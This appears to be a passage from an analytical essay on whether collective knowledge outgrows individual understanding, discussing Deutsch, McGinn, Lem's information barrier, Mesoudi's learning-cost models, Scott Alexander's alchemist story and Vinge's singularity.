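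Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, which left few from the period when the change was supposed to have happened. They concluded that brain size had been stable for as long as our species has existed, about 300,000 years. They also noted that farming and complex societies began at very different times in different places, so they would not expect a single worldwide date for a decline. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that the open questions are when and why.

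Villmoare and Grabowski's criticism of the sample is hard to answer, so the evidence that brain size fell 3,000 years ago is weak. Even a real decline in size would not establish a decline in C, because brain size tends to follow body size and is only a rough guide to ability. Such a slow change also could not affect the gap much today, when the scientific literature doubles in less than twenty years.

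The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture has improved thinking. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she proposes that people learn some of their basic mental abilities from others, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. In her account, children inherit general traits, such as a good memory and an interest in other people, and use them to acquire ways of thinking that earlier generations developed. She models this process on reading. Learning to read reorganises part of the brain, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved an instinct for it.

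Deaf people in Nicaragua provide some evidence for the claim about understanding other minds. They began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, and the first signers had few signs for mental states such as believing and knowing. As adults, these signers were worse than younger ones at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, but they improved after they learned more of these signs. Some psychologists reply that, in experiments, babies can follow other people's beliefs before they can talk. This would suggest that the ability is largely inborn, but attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results.

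Heyes could be wrong about imitation or language and still be right that people inherit better ways to think. Reading lets people learn from authors they will never meet. Hindu-Arabic numerals let a ten-year-old multiply 47 by 36 in about a minute, which would have taken most Roman adults much longer, even though their brains were the same size.

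## Whether deeper theories keep knowledge within one person's reach

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), also uses numerals as an example, but for a much bolder claim. As a child, he was told that a learned person in ancient times could know everything that was known, but that nobody today could learn more than a tiny fraction of what is known. He refused to believe the second part. He argues in the first chapter that it is nearly the reverse of the truth, because we are moving towards a state in which one person could understand everything that anyone understands.

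### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's first premise is that to know something is to understand it. Nobody needs to memorise the 600,000 known species of beetle. Deutsch can't define understanding exactly, but says it is roughly knowing why things are so as well as what they are. Nielsen similarly separated deep ideas from rote detail.

The second premise is that one theory can explain endless facts. No astronomer could memorise every recorded position of the planets, but many understand planetary motion as fully as anyone does, because Einstein's general theory of relativity explains all of it. Given the facts about a planet they had never heard of, they could work out its orbit, so they don't need to learn it in advance.

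Deutsch makes an exception for quasars, the extremely bright sources at the centres of some galaxies. Physicists now think they consist of hot matter falling into black holes, which existing theories already allowed for. But working this out took years of research, so he counts the explanation as something a person must learn separately. His test is whether applying a theory takes creative thought or only calculation. He admits that the line is hard to draw. The distinction matters because every creative application adds to what one person has to learn.

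Third, new theories make old ones redundant. Copernicus's astronomy replaced Ptolemy's, decimal notation simplified arithmetic, and Faraday and Maxwell merged electricity and magnetism into one theory. Deutsch says the old theory is then "demoted" to a set of facts. A mathematician who had never heard of Roman numerals would learn nothing new about numbers from learning that XIX times XVII is CCCXXIII.

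The last premise is about two opposing trends. Knowledge gets broader as people open up new subjects, which leaves more to learn. It also gets deeper as general theories replace several narrower ones. Deutsch holds that, "slowly but surely, depth is winning." His main example is the medieval master builder, who had a rule of thumb for the thickness of each familiar kind of wall, which could be hopelessly wrong for an unfamiliar one. Builders today use one theory for walls of any material, even on the Moon, and look up the material's strength. Deutsch concludes that a modern architect understands incomparably more than the master builder did, without longer or harder training.

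He expects a person to be able to understand everything that people have explained so far, not everything there is. Even that requires the world to be unified enough for theories to keep merging. He thinks the merging is well under way, and that quantum theory and the theories of evolution, knowledge and computation already form a single, wide-ranging explanation.

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on its last premise. Suppose people understand the world through 100 theories and add 20 every decade, while unification makes a fixed share of the older ones redundant. If that share is 10% a decade, the total climbs towards 200. At 20% it stays at 100, and at 40% it falls towards 50. But if the number of theories added each decade keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the total eventually grows at the same rate, whatever the share. Even people who could forget every older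 theory would still have to learn the latest decade's. For Deutsch to be right, then, unification has to be frequent and the supply of separate new theories has to stop accelerating. He doesn't count the theories added or the ones that become redundant.

### The oracle

Deutsch's argument also requires understanding to be more than correct prediction. Otherwise, anyone who had memorised the right formulas would count as understanding the planets. He imagines an alien scientist giving us an "oracle", a machine that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Instrumentalists regard theories as mere tools for prediction, so on their view we would then have no use for theories except as entertainment.

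If engineers described a spaceship to the oracle and it predicted an explosion on take-off, they still wouldn't know why the ship would explode or what to change. Scientists, similarly, would need a theory before they knew which experiment to ask about. The oracle would therefore replace laboratories and test flights, but not theories. Deutsch points out that the physical world is already something like this oracle, because anyone who does an experiment gets the result without an explanation.

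He goes too far, though, when he says engineers would have to understand the ship before they could begin to improve it. In Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex's experiment with shuffled payoffs, people improved their settings even though there was nothing to understand. With an oracle, they could have tried all 20,736 settings and picked the best.

This method fails when there are too many possibilities. A spaceship with 100 parts, each available in 12 versions, has 12¹⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10¹⁰⁸, far more than anyone could test with the oracle. Engineers might still make progress through small changes if their first design nearly worked. If almost every change made the design fail, they would need some idea of why the ship explodes. Understanding therefore helps greatly in narrowing the search, but not every improvement requires it. The argument also wouldn't apply to a machine that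 proposed designs as well as testing them.

### How astronomers got rid of epicycles

Astronomy is Deutsch's best case, although the history is more complicated than his one-sentence version. Seen from the Earth, planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards for a while. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, reproduced this by moving each planet around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger one. For each of the five known planets, one of these two motions matched the Sun's yearly motion, and nothing in the theory explained why. Copernicus could explain it, because in his theory the Earth goes round the Sun once a year, and that single motion affects how all five planets appear to move. Mars, for example, seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

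But Copernicus still built his orbits from circles, and he needed small epicycles of his own to match the observations. Astronomers could drop them only after Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that the orbits are ellipses. Kepler also found a rule that connects them:

T² = a³

where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's. Mars has an a of 1.524, so T is the square root of 3.54, or 1.88 years. For Jupiter, a is 5.20 and T is 11.9 years. Newton later derived Kepler's rules from a law of gravity that also covers comets and tides.

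Students today can therefore predict the planets' positions far better than Ptolemy could, without learning his system. In this part of astronomy, the amount a newcomer must learn before adding something new (R) fell while collective knowledge (K) grew. But astronomy now also covers the insides of stars, the history of galaxies and much else that Ptolemy's students never had to learn, so the example doesn't show that R fell for astronomy as a whole.

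### Detail that resists compression

Deutsch gives no figures to support his claim about architects' training. The patent records that Jones used to study the burden of knowledge suggest the opposite, since inventors became more specialised and started at a slightly older age. Comparing an architect with a master builder is also misleading, because the job has changed. The master builder could design a cathedral and direct its construction, while someone designing a hospital today relies on structural engineers, fire-safety consultants and ventilation specialists.

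Jones and Deutsch could both be right, because Jones counts every fact and technique an inventor's work requires, while Deutsch counts only explanations. One person might be able to understand every explanation, but R could still rise in any field where progress depends on detail.

In his classic essay *More Is Different* (1972), the Bell Laboratories physicist Philip Anderson explained why detail matters. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct everything else from them.

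One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule in which a nitrogen atom sits on top of three hydrogen atoms like the tip of a pyramid. The nitrogen can slip through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, about 30 billion times a second. The laws of physics are the same for both orientations, and over time the molecule spends equal time in each. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism has about 40 atoms and never flips, so it stays left-handed or right-handed even though the laws are the same for both. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*, and someone who knew only the laws would have found it very hard to foresee all its forms. Superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance, are another case. Physicists had all the basic laws needed to explain superconductivity 30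 years before they explained it.

Anderson concluded that chemistry, cell biology and psychology each need new laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the basic ones. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) marked the essay's anniversary with eight scientists' choices of the most interesting examples from their own fields.

This doesn't refute Deutsch, who agrees that particle physics can't explain everything. He asks why a particular copper atom is at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in London. The answer involves the war, Churchill's leadership and the custom of honouring such people with bronze statues. Someone who could calculate the atom's path from the mine to the statue would still not know why it was there.

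However, Anderson identifies a lasting source of breadth, because each level of complexity has its own theories. His own subject, broken symmetry, also gives Deutsch some support. It covers crystals, liquid crystals, some magnets and superconductors, so anyone who learns the general idea has less to learn about each. But explaining superconductivity took decades of creative work, so by the quasar test it still counts as something to learn separately.

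Natural selection is a deep theory that explains why animals have eyes that work, but nobody could deduce from it how the human eye is wired. In humans and other vertebrates, nerves and blood vessels lie in front of the light-sensitive layer and leave a blind spot, a flaw that squid don't have. An eye surgeon has to learn this arrangement, along with thousands of other accidents of evolutionary history.

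There is also a mathematical limit on how far descriptions can shrink. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n binary digits has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself, because there are too few short descriptions. The records of planetary positions are a rare exception, since a few laws and starting values generate them all. A list of which drugs work against which bacteria probably compresses much less.

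Deutsch admits that much of medicine still consists of rules of thumb. He expects this to change as researchers find the same molecular mechanisms behind different diseases, so that doctors can work out treatments from general theories. One such theory, the germ theory of disease, explains the cause of both cholera and tuberculosis, but a doctor couldn't work out from it alone that cholera patients mainly need fluids while tuberculosis patients need several antibiotics for months. Deutsch can reply that treatments are facts to look up. But the more he classes as fact, the less his ideal person could do by understanding everything.

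### Whether some truths are closed to human minds

At the end of the chapter, Deutsch says it isn't really important whether one person can understand everything humanity understands. He cares more about whether the world itself is comprehensible. There could be truths that no human could grasp, even if one person could learn everything people had explained so far.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch denies that there are such truths. He calls people *universal explainers*, who can explain anything that can be explained. He bases this partly on the theory of computation. A universal computer can do any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval (2024), he said that aliens might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but not ones that could compute anything ours can't. He thinks our brains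 are universal in the same way.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable to us, a conclusion he considers no better than belief in the supernatural.

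What this claim implies about people depends on what counts as a tool. Fourmilab's review of the book counts telescopes and computers as tools, and perhaps also "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If our descendants' understanding counts as ours, the claim no longer implies much about people as they are now.

A person can also compute something without understanding it. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines calculating an enormous number by following rules in an endless notebook. The commenter could get the right answer without being able to say anything about what it meant. If most of the calculation happens on paper, any understanding may belong to the person and the notebook together. Einstein's pencil helped him because he could understand the important results and reason further from them.

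The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast told Deutsch that more than a fifth of Americans in a literacy survey couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that some people with brain damage would need better hardware as well as better software. So even he accepts that a human brain can fall below the threshold, and the claim of universality can apply only to brains above it.

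The philosopher Colin McGinn argues for a limit on understanding that more speed and memory wouldn't remove. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the idea of an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks people are closed in the same way to whatever feature of the brain produces consciousness.

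McGinn reaches this conclusion by elimination. When we look inward, we find our experiences, but not how they depend on a brain. When we examine a brain, we perceive only things laid out in space, and he can't imagine any spatial feature that would make the connection understandable. He also argues that we can't infer the connection the way physicists inferred atoms, because we introduce unobservable things only to explain what we have observed, and physical observations of a brain never require more than a physical explanation. Even descendants with much larger frontal lobes wouldn't understand the connection as long as they formed their concepts in these ways.

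If McGinn is right, Deutsch's dilemma fails. The missing explanation would be entirely natural, and perhaps easy for a very different kind of mind. But the last step of the elimination is weak, because neuroscientists don't have to start from physical observations alone. They can also ask people what they are experiencing and look for a theory that covers both. McGinn also concedes that John Locke seems to have been wrong in thinking that the true science of matter would always be beyond us.

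In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitive. Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe a particle in two places at once, even if nobody can picture it. People might likewise discover the true theory of consciousness and still find it baffling. This is a good reply to McGinn's appeals to bewilderment, but a weaker one to his argument about how we form concepts, which is meant to show that we couldn't arrive at the theory at all. Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have shown that every truth is accessible to us.

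McGinn's limit would also be unrelated to the gap between collective knowledge and individual understanding. If the way people form concepts prevents them from understanding consciousness, it did so in 1600 too, when there was far less to learn.

### Limits of time and memory

Even if people are universal explainers, they have limited time. The mathematician Alan Turing modeled computing on a clerk with a limited number of states of mind and unlimited paper. A finite brain can therefore carry out any computation in principle, given enough paper and time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that how much time and memory a problem requires matters to philosophy, not just whether a computer could ever solve it.

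Suppose a puzzle consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more choice in the same time.

People run out of time much sooner. Someone who studies 2,000 hours a year for 50 years has six million minutes. An explanation with 100 million steps, each taking a minute to follow, would fill about 17 such careers. Seventeen people could share the work, which would give them distributed understanding, or a computer could check every step.

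One person could understand the whole only if somebody found a shorter explanation, which is the kind of depth Deutsch describes, but universality doesn't guarantee that one exists. In the interview with Naval, Deutsch reused an example from *The Beginning of Infinity*, a huge arrangement of dominoes in which one domino never falls. You could predict this by following every collision, but the explanation, a fact about prime numbers, is far shorter. He added that there are other arrangements nobody will be able to explain for 10,000 years, and some, which involve adding dominoes forever, that nobody will ever be able to explain.

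## The wall as a halt in progress

If there are only so many people, each with only so many hours, discovery might one day slow or stop. Stanisław Lem, better known for the science-fiction novel *Solaris*, made the most detailed case for this in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the distant future of technology. According to Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), he admitted that *Summa* "sank without a trace" when it came out, and no complete English translation appeared until 2013.

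### Science as a channel

Lem took his central idea from information theory. A channel, such as a telephone line, can carry only a limited amount of information at a time. He treated science as the channel that connects a civilisation with the world, and each scientist as one line in it. A society that wants more information therefore has to recruit more scientists. But their results raise new questions, so it soon needs even more. The information and the number of scientists both grow exponentially until there is nobody left to recruit. Lem called this point the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

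Lem didn't expect discovery to stop there. Science would still grow in step with the population, but new topics would keep appearing faster than people to study them. He thought this had already begun. The discovery of X-rays had drawn a considerable share of the world's physicists, while by the 1960s an equally important discovery attracted a fraction of a percent of them. He compared scientists to a line of people advancing into a widening space. The line can stay evenly spaced while newcomers keep joining, but the gaps grow once they stop.

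The gaps matter because nobody knows in advance which research will pay off. Lem compared research to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of which win. Anyone who buys all the tickets gets all the prizes, but someone who buys half might get none. But if the winning tickets are scattered at random, half the tickets should include about 500 winners, and the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. A society that could study only half of all topics would therefore make about half the discoveries, which is a slowdown but hardly a catastrophe.

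Lem's worry makes more sense when discoveries depend on each other. He imagined a phenomenon that researchers could detect only after they had studied several others. If a discovery requires ten earlier results, and society has an even chance of pursuing each one, the chance that it pursues all ten is only about one in a thousand.

He expected the effects to arrive late, because industry could draw on unused theory for another hundred years or so. A crisis would follow, and it might involve energy. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people probably couldn't have developed nuclear power in the middle of the twentieth, because developing it took enormous amounts of energy. A society has to learn how to use its next source of energy before the current one runs out, so it sometimes has to learn quickly.

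Nautilus describes the barrier as the point where human brains can no longer cope with the flood of information. That is a limit on what one mind can hold (C), but Lem's main argument is about the number of minds, so it would apply even if every scientist could easily learn everything in the field.

Lem also worried about overloaded readers, though mostly in a long endnote. He thought scientists might find it cheaper to repeat an experiment than to look for the paper that reported it. He feared that everyone would end up a librarian unless people found much better ways to search the literature within fifty years. He wanted a new discipline, "ariadnology", to guide researchers through the labyrinth of existing findings. Scientists can now search millions of papers in seconds, so searching the literature has turned out to be easier than he feared.

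### Lem's figures and what happened

Lem relied on Price's work on the growth of science. Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) gives Price's rule that the number of journals doubles every 15 years and grows tenfold every half-century. In 1964, Lem put the number at about 100,000 and forecast a million by 2000. But 36 years of growth at that rate would have produced only about 530,000, so his starting figure fits 1950 better than 1964. The figure was also much too high as a count of journals still in print, because Price had counted every journal ever founded.

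There are far fewer than a million journals today. infoDOCKET's *STM Association Releases 50th Anniversary Edition of STM Report* (2018) gives a publishers' count of 33,100 active peer-reviewed journals in English, which published about 3 million articles a year. That count omits many journals. *University journal publishers* (Nazarovets, Laakso and Taşkın, 2026) counted 19,414 journals run by universities in 148 countries, only about 35% of which publish solely in English. Even if the two lists didn't overlap, the total would be about 52,500. The number of papers has kept up with Lem's forecast much better. Bornmann and colleagues' figures imply that it doubled every 14 years between 1952 and 2018, so the growth must have come from more papers per journal rather than more journals.

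Lem's forecast for scientists was further off. He thought their number was doubling every ten years, and that at this pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. His doubling time doesn't give that result. In the early 1960s, somewhat more than a million of the world's roughly 3.3 billion people were researchers. Five doublings would bring them to about 1% of that population. Including everyone would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly 120 years, even without population growth.

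The number of researchers has also grown more slowly than he assumed. *Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021) cites a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million full-time equivalents in 2013, about 0.1% of the world's population. By 2018 there were about 8.9 million, according to NACOSTI's *Countries Spend Less than 1% of GDP on Research* (2021). UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* reports a rise of 13.7% in four years. At that rate, the number would double every 22 years.

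Researchers are still becoming a larger share of the population. Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure* repeats UN figures of 1,143 researchers per million people in 2015 and 1,352 in 2021. If that growth rate continued, one person in twenty would be a researcher after about 130 years, and everyone would be one after about 236.

Lem expected the growth curve to bend 30 to 70 years after he wrote, between 1994 and 2034. If he was right about the ten-year doubling in the 1960s, growth in the number of researchers has slowed roughly when he expected. But the world can't have run out of people when only about one in 740 does research. Governments and companies decide how many researchers to employ, and they could still pay for more. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that research spending grew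 4.9% a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, rising from 1.71% to 1.92% of the world's economic output.

Lem's estimate that discoveries double only every 30 years is more troubling. At his rates, the number of scientists doubles three times in that period, so eight times as many scientists make only twice as many discoveries, and each makes a quarter as many as before. Discoveries thus grow with the cube root of the number of scientists. If that relationship still held and scientists doubled every 22 years, discoveries would double every 66 years. Progress could slow a great deal long before the supply of new scientists ran out.

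However, Lem didn't explain what he counted as a discovery, and the result depends heavily on that definition. A review of Price in The New York Review of Books gives 20 years as the doubling time for really good scientific work. With the number of scientists doubling every ten years, discoveries would then grow with the square root of that number, so four times as many scientists would produce twice as many discoveries. Bloom and colleagues also found that output per researcher was falling, though they measured output by percentage growth.

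### A win, a draw or a defeat

Lem described what might follow as a strategy game between Civilisation and Nature, with three possible results.

To win, a civilisation would need a channel that it could widen without limit. Lem thought artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because each one would be another line in the same kind of channel, and a society can't keep adding lines forever. If machines multiplied the capacity for research by 1,000 and the need for research doubled every ten years, society would be back at the barrier after a century. If they multiplied it by a million, this would take two centuries. The AI agents that now do some research would count as artificial scientists of this kind, at least while they work much as human researchers do.

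This reply holds only if the need for research keeps doubling. In Lem's account, that need comes from every lead that somebody could follow. But a society can leave many leads for later without collapsing, so it isn't obvious that it must always keep up.

Lem saw more promise in an *intelligence amplifier*, an idea he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Lem estimated that if it multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machines multiply a worker's strength, its user would have an IQ of 10,000. This number has no meaning, since IQ compares people with the rest of the population. The difficulty is building a machine cleverer than its designer. Lem argued that if the designer wrote out all its instructions beforehand, they would limit how clever it could be.

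Lem's most radical proposal, and the only one he thought could lead to complete victory, was an *information farm* that would extract knowledge from nature without a brain, human or electronic. His model was evolution, which built up information in the hereditary material of living things over billions of years without anyone understanding it. The people who adjusted sliders with shuffled payoffs in Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex's experiment made progress in a similar way, by trying things and keeping what worked.

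Even so, Lem worried that the farm would relieve the shortage of discoverers but leave too few people who could judge the discoveries. A mindless farm would turn up important facts, such as a way to travel between galaxies, alongside useless ones, such as a way to dye Jupiter's clouds gold, and someone would have to choose between them. Lem imagined people in the early Middle Ages suddenly receiving all of twentieth-century technology. They could not have absorbed more than a small fraction of it, or made sensible decisions about which parts to use.

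In a draw, a civilisation would give up trying to keep pace with nature and enclose itself in a world of its own making. It would need enough energy to last for millions of years. It could go on developing by studying and changing that world, where it could control how much new information arrived. Nobody outside could see it, which Lem thought might explain why astronomers find no signs of other civilisations.

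A defeated civilisation would run short of researchers and concentrate on a few subjects. Eventually it would lack researchers for those too and have to drop more of them. The sciences depend on each other, so cutting back physics would eventually harm chemistry and medicine. Such a civilisation might learn to survive changes in its star and then succumb to an epidemic, or stop studying history and forget its past. Its government might have to limit births or tell people which profession to enter. Lem expected centuries of ups and downs rather than a sudden collapse, but he thought that early decisions about what to neglect would become increasingly hard to reverse.

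He insisted that he wasn't predicting the end of civilisation. He wrote that only someone who thinks the future must be the present with larger numbers would read the argument that way. Three centuries of explosive growth might be just one stage in history.

### When learning takes up a lifetime

More researchers wouldn't help if each of them needed a whole life to reach the research frontier. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, added this possibility to Henrich's model of population size. In Henrich's version, a large enough population keeps improving for ever, because the skill never becomes harder to copy. Mesoudi made the loss from copying proportional to how much there was to copy:

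change in mean skill per generation = −αz + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here z is the previous generation's mean skill, N is the population, β is how much copies vary, and α now measures how fast the loss grows with skill. The gain on the right stays the same in every generation. The loss grows with z until it cancels the gain, and improvement stops at

z_max = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

With α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and 100 people, the ceiling is 1.30, and a population that starts with no skill gets 89% of the way there in ten generations. With 10,000 people, the ceiling is 2.45. Making the population a hundred times larger therefore less than doubles the ceiling, while halving α doubles it.

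This equation produces growth that slows from the start, which doesn't look much like the history of science. Mesoudi therefore also built a computer simulation in which each person has a fixed amount of effort, λ, to use over a lifetime. Knowledge consists of steps that people must learn in order, as they learn algebra before calculus. Copying a step takes c_s effort, and each attempt to discover a new one takes more, c_i. People first copy what the previous generation knew, then use any remaining effort to try to add to it.

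Someone who has copied s steps has λ − s × c_s left. Discovery ends when that is too little to pay for one more attempt, which gives approximately

s_max = (λ − c_i)/c_s

In Mesoudi's standard case, λ is 1,000, c_i is 10 and c_s is 5, so progress stops after about 198 steps.

| | Lifetime effort (λ) | Cost of discovery (c_i) | Cost of copying (c_s) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 198 |
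| Easier discovery | 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 199 |
| Better teaching | 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 396 |
| Longer working lives | 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 398 |

Better teaching or longer lives can therefore double the number of steps. Easier discovery hardly changes that number and just gets people to the ceiling sooner.

Population size matters little. In the simulation, each step has 100 possible versions, many of them useless and a few very good. A larger population is more likely to find the best version, but its members can't reach any more steps. When learners could copy the best version of each step from anyone, adding people beyond about 100 made no difference. When they copied everything from the single most successful person, adding people helped until the population reached about 1,000, but the ceiling was lower because learners inherited that person's mistakes. Mesoudi suggests that Newton's alchemy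 may have been such a mistake.

Lem's civilisation could at least delay the halt by adding scientists, human or artificial. In Mesoudi's simulation, a society at the ceiling gains nothing from additional scientists unless they can learn more in a lifetime than its existing members.

Mesoudi also modelled the way new knowledge can make further progress easier, as printing did for learning and new instruments did for discovery. In one set of runs, copying a step initially took 100 units of effort and discovering one took 200, so people could reach only 8 steps. If both fell to 1, people could reach 999. Knowledge grew slowly at first, then very fast, and then levelled off in an S-shaped curve like the one Price expected.

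Growth levelled off because Mesoudi required every step to take at least 1 unit. Without that minimum, he notes, it would continue for ever. The ceiling also depends on old steps never becoming unnecessary. Deutsch would reject this assumption, since students of astronomy no longer have to learn Ptolemy's system. If new theories removed steps as fast as researchers added them, people could go on making discoveries indefinitely, because R, the amount someone must know to make the next advance, would stay level.

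Mathematics is Mesoudi's best evidence that the steps people must learn accumulate. British pupils learn the subject roughly in the order in which people discovered it, with arithmetic at 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18. At 22, a master's student may reach measure theory, which dates from around 1900, and studies nothing newer. Yet some of these students prove new theorems a few years later. They can't have learned all the mathematics of the past century in that time, so they must have skipped most of it and studied one branch up to current research. Everyone in the simulation learns the same sequence, which Mesoudi acknowledges as a limitation.

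Learning costs don't always hold a culture back, either. *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture* reports another set of simulations, in which learning costs reduced the number of useful skills in large or well-connected populations. But when selection was extremely strong and groups interacted, populations with learning costs ended up with more skills than those without them.

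### The alchemists

*Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, takes the same idea to its extreme. A king's son is dying, and only the kingdom's greatest alchemists might save him, but they refuse to interrupt their studies for even a few weeks. One of the guild's less gifted members explains why to the king's messenger.

He asks the messenger to imagine a science in which people live for 70 years and learn ten times as fast as they discover. Nobody can add anything without first learning everything, and nobody can divide the work. The first student does 70 years of research and writes it down. The second learns all of it in 7 years and spends the other 63 on research, which brings the total to 133. The third needs 13.3 years to learn that much, has 56.7 left and brings the total to about 190. (The story says 200, a slip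 in the arithmetic.) In general,

next total = total + 70 − total/10

This is Mesoudi's equation with different numbers. The gain is a constant 70 years of research, and the loss is a tenth of what people already know, so the two cancel at 700 years. The total after n students is 700 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which approaches 700 but never reaches it. The fiftieth student has less than five months left for research and the hundredth has less than a day, so a few weeks at a prince's bedside would set the guild back by generations.

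The alchemist then suggests better textbooks. If an editor rewrote everything so that students could learn it in a twentieth of the time it took to discover, the limit would rise to 1,400 years. But editors can improve only what they understand, so they must spend most of their own lives learning it. Writing textbooks also takes time to master, so the guild trains teachers, and teachers of teachers, who run into the same problem. Any fixed speed of learning sets a fixed limit, which would disappear only if the speed kept rising without end.

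The alchemists want an elixir of immortality, which would solve the problem by making life long enough. The alchemist admits that real architecture doesn't work like this, since architects can make discoveries before mastering everything, and one can work on walls while another works on windows. His limit applies only to an art whose parts no one can learn separately.

### What specialisation changes

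Readers of the story disagreed about whether dividing a subject removes the limit. One commented that division affects only how much people can build before they reach it. Another suggested that a field could keep splitting into branches small enough for one person to manage.

Mesoudi's figure of 198 steps can illustrate the second reader's idea. Suppose everyone learns the same 50 steps and then chooses a branch, which can have another 148 steps before it stops. Ten branches hold 1,530 steps, including the shared 50, and a thousand hold 148,050. Collective knowledge can keep growing as long as people find new branches and there are researchers to work on them, even though no individual gets beyond step 198.

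Progress is harder when a discovery requires knowledge of two branches. Someone who had to master both completely would need 346 steps, more than a lifetime allows. Two specialists can make the discovery together if each needs only the other's results, as in Hardwig's chain of five people. If they need to understand each other's reasoning in detail, they may be unable to make it.

The reader who proposed the branches also saw that if every pair of branches needs a scholar who knows both, the number of these scholars grows with the square of the number of branches. A hundred branches form a manageable 4,950 pairs, but ten thousand form almost 50 million, more than five times the number of researchers in the world in 2018. This would bring back Lem's shortage of people, although linking two distant specialities would probably be of little use in most cases.

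### How long it might take

Jones's patent data allow a rough estimate of when learning would fill a whole life. He found that the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. If people now start at 30 and that rise continues, they will start at 70 after about 600 years, because

(70 − 30) / 0.066 ≈ 606

A later study by Jones, which Mesoudi cites, gives a similar answer. The age at which Nobel prize winners and great inventors were most likely to make their major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. At that rate, that age would reach 70 in roughly 530 years.

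The effect over a single century would be modest. A working life that now runs from age 30 to 70 would shrink from 40 years to 33.4. Society could make up the lost research time with 20% more researchers, which would take under six years at the 2014 to 2018 growth rate.

A barrier is still possible, because the rise might speed up. If the yearly increase itself doubled every 50 years, people would start at 70 after about 160 years instead of 600. But the evidence doesn't confirm that a barrier is coming. The 0.66 figure comes from a couple of decades of patents and from inventors aged 25 to 35, which is a weak basis for a forecast 600 years ahead. Better teaching could stop the rise, and longer healthy lives could raise the limit.

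Inventors can also specialise more instead of starting later, as they do in Jones's model, so the starting age could stay at 30 while teams grew. If the number of inventors per patent kept growing at the rate Jones found, an average patent would need about 4,000 inventors after 600 years. This is not a forecast, but a society in that position could hit Lem's barrier even if all its inventors still started at 30.

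## The wall as a limit on prediction and comprehension

Lem feared that discovery would slow down because society would run out of scientists. Vernor Vinge instead imagined that something smarter than people would drive progress, and that people could neither foresee that progress nor keep up with it. In a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives no earlier example of the word in this sense. Vinge thought the prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, they had to put a nuclear war in between, which held progress back enough for readers to recognise the world.

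Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed their wildest ideas millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable. When Vinge began writing, he could easily find ideas that took decades to become familiar. By 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Salon (1999) reported that the pace of real events had pushed him to leave superintelligent machines out of his next novel, *A Deepness in the Sky*.

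A novelist's difficulties are weak evidence about the future, because a novel needs characters that readers can care about and a forecast doesn't. But Vinge also had an argument. Humans can test an idea in their heads, while most animals have to wait for natural selection to test it. Vinge thought that minds that could do this much faster would surpass humans by as much as humans surpass other animals. He expected superhuman intelligence to come from computers, large networks, people closely linked to machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

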